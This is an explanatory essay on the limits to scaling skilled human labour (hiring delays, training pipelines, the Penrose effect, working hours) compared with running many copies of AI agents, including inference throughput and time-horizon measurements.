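# Limits on scaling skilled human labour compared with AI agents

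## What is compared, and what counts as a hard limit

Suppose a software company needs a thousand more good engineers by next month. It has to find them, persuade them to leave their jobs, and wait while they serve out their notice and learn an unfamiliar codebase. It will almost certainly miss the deadline. A company that already runs an AI model and wants a thousand more copies of it can load the model's file onto more computers, owned or rented, and each new copy starts work with the same abilities as the first. Both companies face obstacles, only some of which they can overcome by spending more money.

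Skilled labour here means work that needs long training or experience, such as engineering, research, medicine, law or management. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses an example from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent makes the plan and carries it out.

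An AI agent runs on a model whose weights are the billions of numbers set by training. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, and many copies can share the same weights. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Models process and generate text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word memo is roughly 4,000 tokens. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the charge for a copy's tokens is the closest equivalent to a worker's wage.

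A hard limit is a bound that no amount of money removes within the period in question. Whether a limit is hard therefore depends on the period, and also on who is hiring. No sum will turn a school leaver into a neurosurgeon by next month, but over fifteen years money and medical schools can produce many neurosurgeons. One company can hire a thousand engineers by outbidding the others, but if every company tries this in the same month, engineers' pay rises while their total number stays the same.

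Many obstacles to scaling are costs that grow in proportion to size. If it costs $50,000 to recruit and equip one engineer, it costs $50 million to recruit and equip a thousand. A large total cost like this is not a hard limit, because a firm that earns more from each engineer than she costs can afford the thousandth on the same terms as the first.

A firm's growth slows when its costs rise faster than its headcount. Suppose a firm employs 5,000 engineers at $200,000 each and has to offer $220,000 to attract another thousand. The original 5,000 will soon want the same, so the new hires cost $220 million in their own pay plus $100 million in raises, or $320,000 each. If total cost grows as n^a, where n is the number of workers and a is greater than 1, doubling the workforce multiplies the cost by 2^a. With a = 2, a firm that quadruples its budget only doubles its staff. A firm facing such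 costs can still grow by spending more, but at some size the next worker costs more than her work is worth, and a sensible firm stops there. From the outside this looks like a hard limit, but the firm will start growing again if the work becomes more valuable or the cost curve flattens.

The same test applies to copies of a model, which need chips and electricity. No buyer can build a chip factory in a month.

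### Fixed and reproducible inputs

Economists make a related distinction between inputs in fixed supply and inputs that people can make more of at a cost. The supply of land in the middle of a city is fixed, so when more people want it, the price rises but the quantity doesn't. The owner then collects more than it would have taken to keep the land in use, an excess that economists call a rent. By contrast, if the price of bricks rises well above the cost of making another one, brickmakers make more and the price comes back down.

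The supply of skilled people is less fixed than that of land but slower to expand than that of bricks. A country can train more anaesthetists, but training takes about a decade, and until then their supply is nearly as fixed as land. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall used the term quasi-rent for what an input earns while its supply is temporarily fixed. Part of a specialist's high pay therefore makes up for the fees and lost wages of training, and the rest is payment for scarcity. In most professions, the scarcity eventually disappears if enough students enrol. For the very best people in a field, it may never disappear, because no course of study reliably produces more of them.

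Copying changes both the training cost and the scarcity premium. Let T be the cost of training one worker and w the cost of employing her for a year. A staff of n people then costs n(T + w) in its first year, because each needs her own training. If a model costs T to train and r per copy to run, n copies cost T + nr. The training cost per copy is T/n, which approaches zero as n grows. T is far larger for a leading AI model than for a person, so by this formula the model is cheaper only if its owner runs a great many copies. The scarcity premium also disappears if there is spare computing capacity. Otherwise, it goes to whoever owns the chips.

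### Where the copying argument comes from

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this decades before capable AI agents existed. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines that scientists learn to model a particular human brain, piece by piece, well enough for the model to act as the original would, before anyone can write human-level software from scratch. Hanson called such a model an upload. A copied upload can start work at once because nobody has to raise it to adulthood or train it for a profession. The upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories can build hardware for it, if funding is available, and the main potential limits are economic and political.

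His example is a contract lawyer who is an upload and is offered money to make a copy of herself. If she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, she may well agree, even if the copy starts life owing the price of its own brain and body. She has a reason to keep copying as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, wages in contract law fall to roughly that income. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of contract lawyers has grown, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one woman.

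Hanson himself noted several of the complications. People learn most of what they know about a job by watching and working with colleagues, so even a very fast upload would need time to become useful in a new post. Copies of one mind might do badly in trades that need varied thinking. If no upload knew a trade, one could borrow money to learn it, then recover the cost by charging well above the cost of making an extra copy, as software companies do. He also thought people who work well together might have themselves copied as a group, which he called a team family.

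Robin Hanson later built a growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which machines at first raise human wages by complementing human work, and can later lower them by taking over most jobs. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world of uploads at length. Between these two works, Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper on brain emulations that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ease of duplication among the advantages that digital minds in general have over biological ones.

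Hanson's lawyer has to agree to be copied, so the wage can't fall below the income she insists on. The operator of a language model doesn't bargain with it, so the price of its work can fall as low as the cost of running it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, applied the argument to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about what follows from its being digital. In his first example, Google could run a million copies of an AI equivalent to Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired engineers, including their judgment and unwritten know-how. Because the company could spread the training cost over thousands of copies, it could afford to give the AI far deeper expertise than any person has time to acquire.

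Patel then says that a company that finds a small team with an unusually good mix of skills could set copies of the whole team to work on a thousand projects at once. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies don't already multiply like this because they consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm cannot even be sure of reproducing its own culture over time.

Patel thinks management would change most. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but Patel suggests that an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers with copies of itself. These copies would review every code change and handle every negotiation according to a single vision. In Patel's account, the firm would then have no principal-agent problem, which arises when workers' aims differ from their employer's and the employer cannot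 see all they do.

The management claim is the boldest, and it depends on an extra assumption. A copied engineer is useful on her own, but thirty thousand copies of a chief executive are useful in the way Patel describes only if they keep agreeing with each other while each learns different things about its own part of the business. His solution, which nobody has used to run a company, is what he calls merging, in which a central model would keep reabsorbing what the copies had learned through summaries, the models' internal representations, or direct changes to the weights.

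Patel says he is 25% sure that his picture roughly describes how such firms will work. He is writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do basically anything a human can do, and not about the next model to come out. His argument depends mostly on that assumption. Copying multiplies an ability that already exists, so Google cannot run a million copies of an AI Jeff Dean until it has one.

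### What agents could do by late 2026

The usual measure of an agent's ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't fix its mistakes will complete twenty steps in a row only 36% of the time.

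AI agents can complete longer tasks on METR's software tests than they appear to manage in real work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in the year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. At 80% reliability, the longest horizon on the chart was 4 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of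 around nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour.

Part of the gap between 9 minutes and 4 hours comes from how task length is measured. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam points out that a specialist who knows the field might finish the same job up to ten times faster. But he calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's, so even a full factor of ten would leave them three to four times as long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which METR (2026) put at 89 days for the period since 2024, moved by less than 10%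 in every variation. A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress, because each doubling may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Length is also only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and OpenAI's 46% would drop to about 21%, but the company reported 35%. Under the same assumption, agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around fifty minutes, far longer than Naam's sixteen. So agents fail many short tasks and complete many long ones, and success depends a lot on the kind of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the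 time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

AI agents seem to be particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as described by MIT Technology Review and relayed in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They have no such check for the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete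 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (TechRadar, 2026) reported that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

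## Hiring and training skilled people

A newly hired engineer needs close supervision for at least her first few months. Economists have measured the time and money that firms spend on each step of hiring and training such workers. Much of the best evidence comes from Germany and Switzerland, where researchers survey firms in detail about their recent skilled hires.

### From the first advertisement to full productivity

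*Recruitment and Vacancy Durations in Germany* (Davis, Röttger and colleagues, 2014) analysed 55,000 hires between 2000 and 2010. On average, employers took 49 days to choose someone and then waited 27 days for them to start. For engineers, chemists, physicists and mathematicians, the two stages took 53 and 33 days. These seem to be working days, so the total is about four months. Employers took just as long to choose miners and building workers but waited only 12 days for them to start, probably because these workers had less notice to serve.

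Hiring doesn't seem to have become faster since then. For permanent jobs in 2018, the two stages took 61 and 35 days, according to *Dauer des Such- und Besetzungsprozesses bei befristeten und unbefristeten Neueinstellungen*, a chart from IAB, the research institute that runs the German survey. Filling jobs takes far longer in some trades. *Hintergrundinfo Medianvakanzzeiten in der Statistik der gemeldeten Arbeitsstellen*, a methods note from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), gives an average of 277 days for building-construction jobs in 2025, though a few vacancies that stay open for years can raise an average like this.

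Part of the delay comes from employers being choosy. Ehrenfried and Holzner found that German firms become more willing to raise pay or hire someone less qualified once they miss their planned start date.

Getting a new skilled worker fully productive costs more than finding her. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, estimate that hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland costs an average of about 16 weeks of wages. The search accounts for 21% of that cost, the new worker's low initial output and formal training for 53%, and the time colleagues spend showing her the work for 26%.

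Researchers estimate the cost of a newcomer's lower output by asking firms how far the newcomer falls short and for how long. *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training* (Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a newcomer who starts at 60% of an experienced colleague's output and gains ten percentage points a month. The shortfall is 40% in the first month, then 30%, 20% and 10%, so the firm loses the equivalent of one month of the experienced colleague's output. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) reports that newcomers take an average of 3.75 months to become fully productive in Germany and Switzerland and about 3.25 months in California.

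Aepli and colleagues found that hiring a worker costs, in total, about a quarter of a year's salary in Switzerland and a third in Germany. At these rates, the firm in the earlier example, which has 5,000 engineers and hires another thousand at $220,000 each, would have a one-time hiring expense of $55 million to $73 million. That is far less than the $320 million a year it would pay in new salaries and in raises for everyone else. The surveys cover occupations that people learn in an apprenticeship of two to four years, so a surgeon or a chip designer probably costs more to hire. Still, the expense alone would rarely stop a profitable firm from growing.

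### Why the cost per hire rises

Each hire also costs more when a firm hires more people at once. Muehlemann and Pfeifer estimated that the total cost of hiring H people grows as H^1.33, so a firm that doubles its hiring pays about 2.5 times as much in total and about 26% more per hire. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that the average hire in Switzerland cost 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on the size of the firm, but the cost of one more hire reached 24 weeks' wages at firms that were already hiring many people.

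Firms tend to hire the easiest recruits first. Once a firm has hired the good applicants who live nearby and want to change jobs, it has to advertise more widely, pay agencies, interview more people per hire or offer higher pay. Jahn (2022) estimated that in Germany a 10% higher wage brings in about 14% more recruits. If that ratio held for larger changes, a firm would need to raise its pay by 64% to double its intake. Employers that pay well and choose carefully would need a raise of about 37%, because their recruitment responds more strongly to pay.

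Competition between employers pushes costs up further. Blatter and colleagues found that average hiring costs fall by more than 5% when unemployment rises by one percentage point, because more suitable people are looking for work. When workers are scarce, some firms leave jobs empty. Among German firms that train apprentices, the share that couldn't fill a skilled job within eight weeks rose from 25% in 2012 to 52% in 2017. Aepli and colleagues noted that these firms' average hiring costs barely changed and their number of hires fell, which suggests they didn't search any harder.

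The difficulty is greatest where few people have the right skill. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied how German firms responded to 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers. On average, the firms raised the pay of the remaining workers and kept more of them. The raises went mostly to people in the same occupation as the worker who had died. The economists inferred from this that an outsider is a poor and expensive substitute for an experienced colleague, especially in a specialised occupation.

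Muehlemann and Pfeifer cite two studies from France, one in which each extra hire cost the same and another in which extra hires became cheaper. Their own sample compares different firms rather than following the same firm as it hires faster. Its average firm employed 24 skilled workers, so the exponent of 1.33 is only a rough guide to costs at a company that hires thousands. They found a clear rise only in the cost of recruiting people. The estimated rise in the cost of absorbing newcomers was about as large, but too imprecise to rule out no rise.

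### The Penrose effect

The economist Edith Penrose thought that absorbing newcomers was the harder problem. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she described a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together". Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007) put this phrase at the centre of her argument in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*. Managers gain this experience only by working in the firm. A company can hire a talented outsider quickly, but existing managers have to spend time teaching her how things work, which leaves them less time for everything else. The number of experienced people therefore limits how much the firm can grow at any moment. That limit rises once this year's newcomers can teach the next ones.

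The time experienced workers can spare for newcomers can limit how fast a firm grows. Suppose a firm has N experienced workers who can each spare a share s of their time, and each newcomer takes up a share t of one experienced worker's year. If the firm hires H people in a year, they need tH years of help, and the experienced workers can give sN. So tH can't exceed sN, and yearly growth, H/N, is at most s/t.

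Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has 1,000 experienced workers who can each spend 10% of their time on training, and that each newcomer takes up 25% of an experienced worker's time for a year. The firm can then spare 100 person-years for training, enough for 400 newcomers, so it can grow by at most 40% a year. If everyone hired in one year can train others the next, growing tenfold at that rate takes about seven years (ln 10 / ln 1.4).

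Staff turnover lowers a firm's maximum growth rate because replacements need teaching too. If 15% of the workforce leaves each year, the firm can grow by only 25% a year, and tenfold growth takes about ten years. The result is almost the same if nobody leaves but new hires need three years before they can teach others.

The surveys of hiring costs give a rough idea of t. From the figures in Aepli et al., the time existing staff spent on a newcomer was worth about 0.7 months of a skilled worker's pay in Switzerland in 2016 and about two months' pay in Germany in 2017–18, so t is roughly 6% and 17% respectively. With s still at 10%, the ceiling would be about 170% a year in Switzerland and 60% in Germany, so few firms in these trades would reach it. The ceiling matters more for work that takes longer to learn on the job, such as designing chips or running a research group.

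A firm can also change s and t. If experienced workers gave half their time to newcomers, the ceiling in the assumed example would rise from 40% to 200% a year, but the firm would get much less of its current work done. Even if they did nothing but teach, each could train only four newcomers a year. A firm can exceed that limit by teaching newcomers in classes, which lowers t, but a class can't easily teach the habits of a particular team.

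Tests of Penrose's theory give it qualified support. Lockett and colleagues followed 6,433 Swedish firms that had grown between 1987 and 1996. Firms that had grown quickly by their own hiring and investment tended to grow more slowly afterwards, but buying other firms didn't slow later growth and may have helped it. A purchased company comes with managers who already know how to work together. However, a firm that grows fast may also run out of good opportunities near its existing business, so the slowdown doesn't prove that a shortage of managers held firms back. The economist Paul Geroski, whom Lockett and colleagues cite, doubted that the costs of expansion were large, because they barely show up in the data on firms' growth.

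Two studies of Japanese companies in the United States come closer to Penrose's mechanism. In *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, fast growth in one period reduced growth in the next in industries that relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words. The same happened in highly globalised and heavily unionised industries. In *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries*, companies that sent more managers from Japan were better able to keep growing. In terms of the formula, those managers gave the companies more experienced time to spare.

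### Training pipelines and the burden of knowledge

A firm can grow by outbidding its competitors for skilled people, but a whole profession has to wait for new people to finish training. In Britain, a future surgeon spends about five years in medical school, two in general hospital posts and eight in surgical training. In 2023, England's National Health Service planned to double medical-school places to 15,000 a year by 2031. A student who starts in 2031 and becomes a surgeon will finish training in about 2046.

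A country can shorten the wait by recruiting abroad, and about two in five doctors in Britain qualified in another country. But this doesn't increase the number of doctors worldwide. Penrose's problem also applies to a whole profession, since expanding a medical school takes doctors away from patients to teach students.

Training chipmaking workers takes less time, but spending more money still does little to speed it up. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it could afford almost any salary, but nobody there had done this exact work before. It sent hundreds of new American engineers to Taiwan for training that lasted a year or more. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, and flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan.

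The engineers had to travel because much of the knowledge they needed was tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, observed that people know more than they can tell. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. No team succeeded from published descriptions alone, even though physicists had written them for other physicists. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

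Training may also take longer as a field advances. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has to learn more than the last to reach the frontier, so researchers either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams. In his 2009 paper on American patents, he found that each decade, inventors' age at their first patent rose by more than half a year and the average team grew by about 17%. In a separate study, he found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

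The amount researchers must learn can also fall. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists made their most important discoveries unusually young in the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics made much of the older theory less relevant. Good textbooks also help. A first-year student can now learn in months the calculus that took mathematicians generations to work out. But over the past century, neither effect was strong enough to stop the age at which scientists make great discoveries from rising.

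### How fast large projects have grown

Several organisations have multiplied their technical staff quickly, so a shortage of skilled people is not a hard limit over several years. These headcounts are rounded, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Workforce | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | very few, summer 1942 | 129,000, June 1944 | no meaningful rate |
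| NASA's own staff | 10,000 in 1960 | 36,000 in 1966 | 24% |
| NASA's contractors | 36,500 in 1960 | 377,000 in 1965 | 60% |
| Infosys | 5,400, March 2000 | 114,000, March 2010 | 36% |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 489,000, March 2021 | 592,000, March 2022 | 21% |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the fastest case of hiring, but most of its workers weren't scientists. In June 1944, about 84,500 workers were building its plants and 40,500 were operating them. The project recruited physicists from universities and company laboratories, along with many refugees from Europe, because training new physicists from scratch would have taken longer than the war.

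The project also redesigned some jobs to need less training. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women recently out of high school operated the machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines were for. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, later recalled that they outproduced a group of scientists with doctorates in a contest. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small variations on the dials, while the operators had learned which way to turn the knobs and when to call for help.

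During the Apollo Moon-landing programme, contractors grew more than twice as fast as NASA. A good part of the tenfold increase came from aircraft and electronics companies moving their large engineering teams from military work to space work. Each company also had its own experienced managers, so no single organisation had to absorb 340,000 newcomers. NASA took over existing teams too, including Wernher von Braun's rocket group, which it acquired from the army in 1960 with more than 4,000 people who had worked together for years.

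The Indian IT services firms come closer to producing their own skilled workers. Infosys hired engineering graduates in bulk and taught them for several months on a campus in Mysore with room for more than ten thousand trainees at a time. It grew 36% a year for a decade, and had to hire even faster because many employees left. The similarity to the 40% ceiling in the assumed example is a coincidence. Tata Consultancy Services was far larger and grew more slowly in percentage terms, but it added more than 100,000 people in one year.

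Both firms hired graduates who already had years of education from Indian colleges, and much of the work, such as maintaining a bank's software, followed procedures that a graduate could learn in months. A laboratory or a hospital lacks this advantage. A company can't turn the same graduates into leading chip architects with one summer of training at Mysore.

### Spreading expertise without the experts

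The operators at Oak Ridge used the physicists' knowledge without learning physics. Many businesses depend on similar arrangements, so the supply of experts has never strictly limited the use of expertise.

A manual is the cheapest way to pass on a skill. In 2009, researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a one-page safety checklist. The page was easy to copy, but a later study found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists. One likely explanation is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

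Franchising adds training and inspection to the manual. McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants, and franchisees own about 95% of them. The owner of a new restaurant gets a tested menu, suppliers, equipment and detailed instructions, and the company checks that she follows them. Because franchisees invest their own money and manage the restaurants, McDonald's doesn't have to find tens of thousands of salaried managers itself. The method works because a hamburger should be the same in every town. A law firm would struggle to franchise its best litigator because her cases differ and clients pay for her judgment.

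Software can both store instructions and carry them out. Once accountants and programmers have written the tax rules into a program, another million people can file their returns with it at almost no extra cost. But the program handles only the cases its makers foresaw, so people with unusual tax situations still pay an accountant.

Outsourcing reduces the time existing experts spend idle, but it doesn't add new ones. For example, a small hospital that can't keep a radiologist busy all night can send its scans to a company whose radiologists serve dozens of hospitals. A capable AI agent would go further than any of these methods to the extent that it can handle cases that written instructions don't cover.

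### What becomes possible with more time

The firm with 5,000 engineers can't add a thousand more by next month at any price, unless it buys another company. It needs about four months to fill the first jobs. At the assumed ceiling of 40% growth a year, it can then absorb the thousand over six months, and the last arrivals need almost four more months to become fully productive. The firm can therefore have all thousand fully productive by about month fourteen if it can pay for them, enough suitable engineers exist, and other firms aren't trying to do the same thing.

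If more people can be trained, a shortage of skilled workers lasts as long as the training does. Over two or three years, an industry can retrain people from neighbouring fields and divide the work so that beginners can do more of it. A shortage of surgeons eases only after ten or fifteen years, and only if experienced surgeons have time to teach. The few people who lead a difficult field may stay scarce even longer, especially if Jones is right that each generation takes longer to reach the frontier.

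## Working hours and working speed

While a firm waits for new engineers, it can ask its current ones to work longer hours. This gets more skilled work done immediately and needs no recruiting. But a week has only 168 hours, and tired people get less done per hour.

### What long weeks produced in 1916

The best-known measurements come from British munitions factories in the First World War. The army urgently needed shells, the government had suspended its limits on working hours, and many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee on workers' health sent investigators to find out how much workers produced in these hours. Pencavel (2014) analysed the investigators' records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

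His main data are 122 weekly observations from a large factory in the Midlands. They cover about 210 women, men and teenage boys in four groups, each doing one step in making fuzes. Average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5, partly because the army's demands changed and raw materials sometimes ran short.

Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each further hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Pencavel's estimates imply that h hours beyond 49 produced as much as h − 0.036h² ordinary hours, so the last 14 hours of a 63-hour week produced about 7 hours' worth of work. A 70-hour week produced about the same as a 56-hour week.

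Part of the loss came from missing a day off. For the same weekly hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. On these estimates, 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. The harm may also last beyond the week. In a follow-up paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) proposed that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one.

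Pencavel concedes that economists used to thousands of data points may find his evidence almost anecdotal. The figures leave out people too ill to come to work, so they may understate the harm from long hours. The threshold also varies by job. In separate data on 43 women who did some of the heaviest work in shell-making, a quarter worked 58 hours or more, yet he found no clear drop in output per hour.

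### Evidence from offices

Work that takes years to learn, unlike turning fuze bodies, has output that is harder to count, so there is less evidence on it. *Productivity and Labor Allocation Within Teams of Knowledge Workers* (Shangguan, DeVaro and Owan, 2023) avoids this problem by using records from a large Japanese architecture and engineering consultancy. The firm agreed the price of each job before starting it, so the researchers could measure how much a team earned per hour.

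After the 2008 financial crisis, the firm's staff worked about 20 fewer hours a month, and its teams earned about 7.5% more per hour. The economists' model attributes only about 2.5 percentage points of this to people working better, and the rest to managers giving a larger share of the work to their most productive people. If a month had previously been about 180 hours, the cut was 11%, and the gain in individual productivity made up for only about a fifth of the lost work. Because the crisis hit the whole industry, the study has no comparison group, and something else could have raised productivity.

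The same records show why the limit on hours matters so much for skilled work. In a six-person team, the busiest member worked more hours than the other five combined. In the model, managers give work to the most productive people first. When business is good, those people run out of time, and the firm has to rely on colleagues who get less done per hour.

Fatigue appears even in short working weeks. *Working hours and productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) found that call-centre agents, most of them part-time, took longer over each call when they worked more hours. IZA, a labour-research institute in Bonn, reports that agents answer only 0.9% more calls when a shift is 1% longer. The loss is small, and the quality of service seemed to rise slightly.

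A firm whose staff already work moderate hours can't expect to cut them without losing output. *Firm Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) found that when Portugal reduced the standard week from 44 to 40 hours in 1996, hourly productivity rose but the affected firms produced less and employed fewer people. The fall in output fits Pencavel's curve, which starts to bend only above 44 hours. But the firms also couldn't cut monthly pay along with hours, so each hour of labour became more expensive.

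Governments also limit how much overtime employers can use. *The Impact of Overtime Limits on Firms and Workers* (Burdin, Kambayashi and Kato, 2026) found that Japan's first binding cap on overtime cut it by 5 hours a month, or 25%.

Full-time workers in the United States average about 42 hours a week, according to Boston College's *Pruning the Workweek*. With four weeks off, that is about 2,000 hours a year. A copy of an AI model that runs all year works 8,760 hours, about 4.4 times as many. Overtime narrows this gap only a little. Someone who worked 63 hours a week for 48 weeks would work about 3,000 hours, but if she tired as the munitions workers did, she would get done what normally takes about 2,700. The copy would still work more than three times that many hours.

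### Shifts, time zones and larger teams

A firm can keep a post filled for all 8,760 hours of the year by having people work in shifts, as hospitals and power stations have done for generations. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the post needs about 4.4 people. In practice it needs five or more, because shifts must overlap and people fall ill.

Night work isn't always less productive. Pencavel found that women who alternated between a week of days and a week of nights produced about 9% more per hour at night. But the wartime committee reported much lower output from women who worked nights permanently, and thought they never got enough sleep. A company with offices in San Francisco, London and Singapore can avoid night work by passing a problem from office to office, so that each team works on it during its own daytime.

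Every change of shift requires a handover. If each team spends an hour of its eight-hour day catching up and another explaining what it has done, three teams working in turn make 18 hours of progress in 24. Some knowledge also gets lost. In 2014, researchers reported that medical errors fell by 23% at nine children's hospitals in North America after the hospitals taught doctors a standard way of handing over patients. Handovers work well when the next person needs only a short list of facts, but an engineer who has spent all day tracking down an obscure fault may have a dozen half-formed suspicions that she can't easily write down.

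Larger teams can do more work in parallel. Ten engineers can test ten components in the time one engineer needs to test one. Work in which every step depends on the previous one, such as some mathematical proofs, can't be divided this way, so a firm needs someone who thinks faster to finish it sooner.

### What sets the speed of a copy

An AI agent doesn't tire, but long jobs pose a problem similar to a handover between human workers. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent has to condense its earlier work into notes, and it may leave out something that matters later.

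A copy's speed depends on how quickly it can produce tokens. A language model generates tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. To calculate each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes more time than the arithmetic.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, works through an example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) using Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

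Reading a model's weights to produce a single token would be wasteful, so operators group many requests into a batch, and one reading produces a token for every copy of the model in the batch. The chips must also read each copy's stored record of the text so far. For a text of about 8,500 tokens, this record is roughly 280 megabytes, and reading it adds only 0.0005 milliseconds per step. Processors that would otherwise be idle can meanwhile process the incoming text of the next batch.

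Epoch AI's formula gives the following speeds for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, without accounting for the inefficiency of real hardware.

| Copies running at once on one rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 435 | 920 | 400,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 870 slows each copy by less than a third and multiplies the rack's output by six. Beyond that, the processors have no spare capacity, so doubling the number of copies halves each one's speed and leaves total output unchanged.

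Longer inputs lower the turning point. With 25,000 tokens of input, it falls from about 870 copies to 130. AI agents often work with long inputs because they have to keep track of files, instructions and the results of earlier steps.

Real systems are slower than the table suggests. Epoch AI compared its formula with published tests and estimated that real systems reach about 65% of the processors' rated speed and 30% of the memory's, and lose about 5 more milliseconds at each step. That delay alone would limit a copy to about 200 tokens a second if each step produced one token, even if the copy had the rack to itself.

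Speculative decoding generates several tokens in one step. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times faster. It doesn't speed up reading the input, so the whole request is between 1.6 and 2 times faster.

An operator can make copies still faster by spreading a model over more chips and running fewer copies on them. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works out both extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind he expected AI companies to have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but together they produce a fifteenth as many tokens, so each token costs about 15 times as much.

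### Comparing copies with people

In a 2025 estimate, Epoch AI used 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, which is about 8 tokens a second, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Its 2026 calculation assumed that users want at least 35 tokens a second from a model, roughly four times as fast. At that speed, a copy working 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time worker would produce about 18 times as many tokens a year.

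A token isn't a fixed amount of work, so the copy may not do 18 times as much work. People do much of their thinking without words. An experienced programmer may see what is wrong with a program almost at once, while a model may have to write out and test several possible explanations before it finds the fault.

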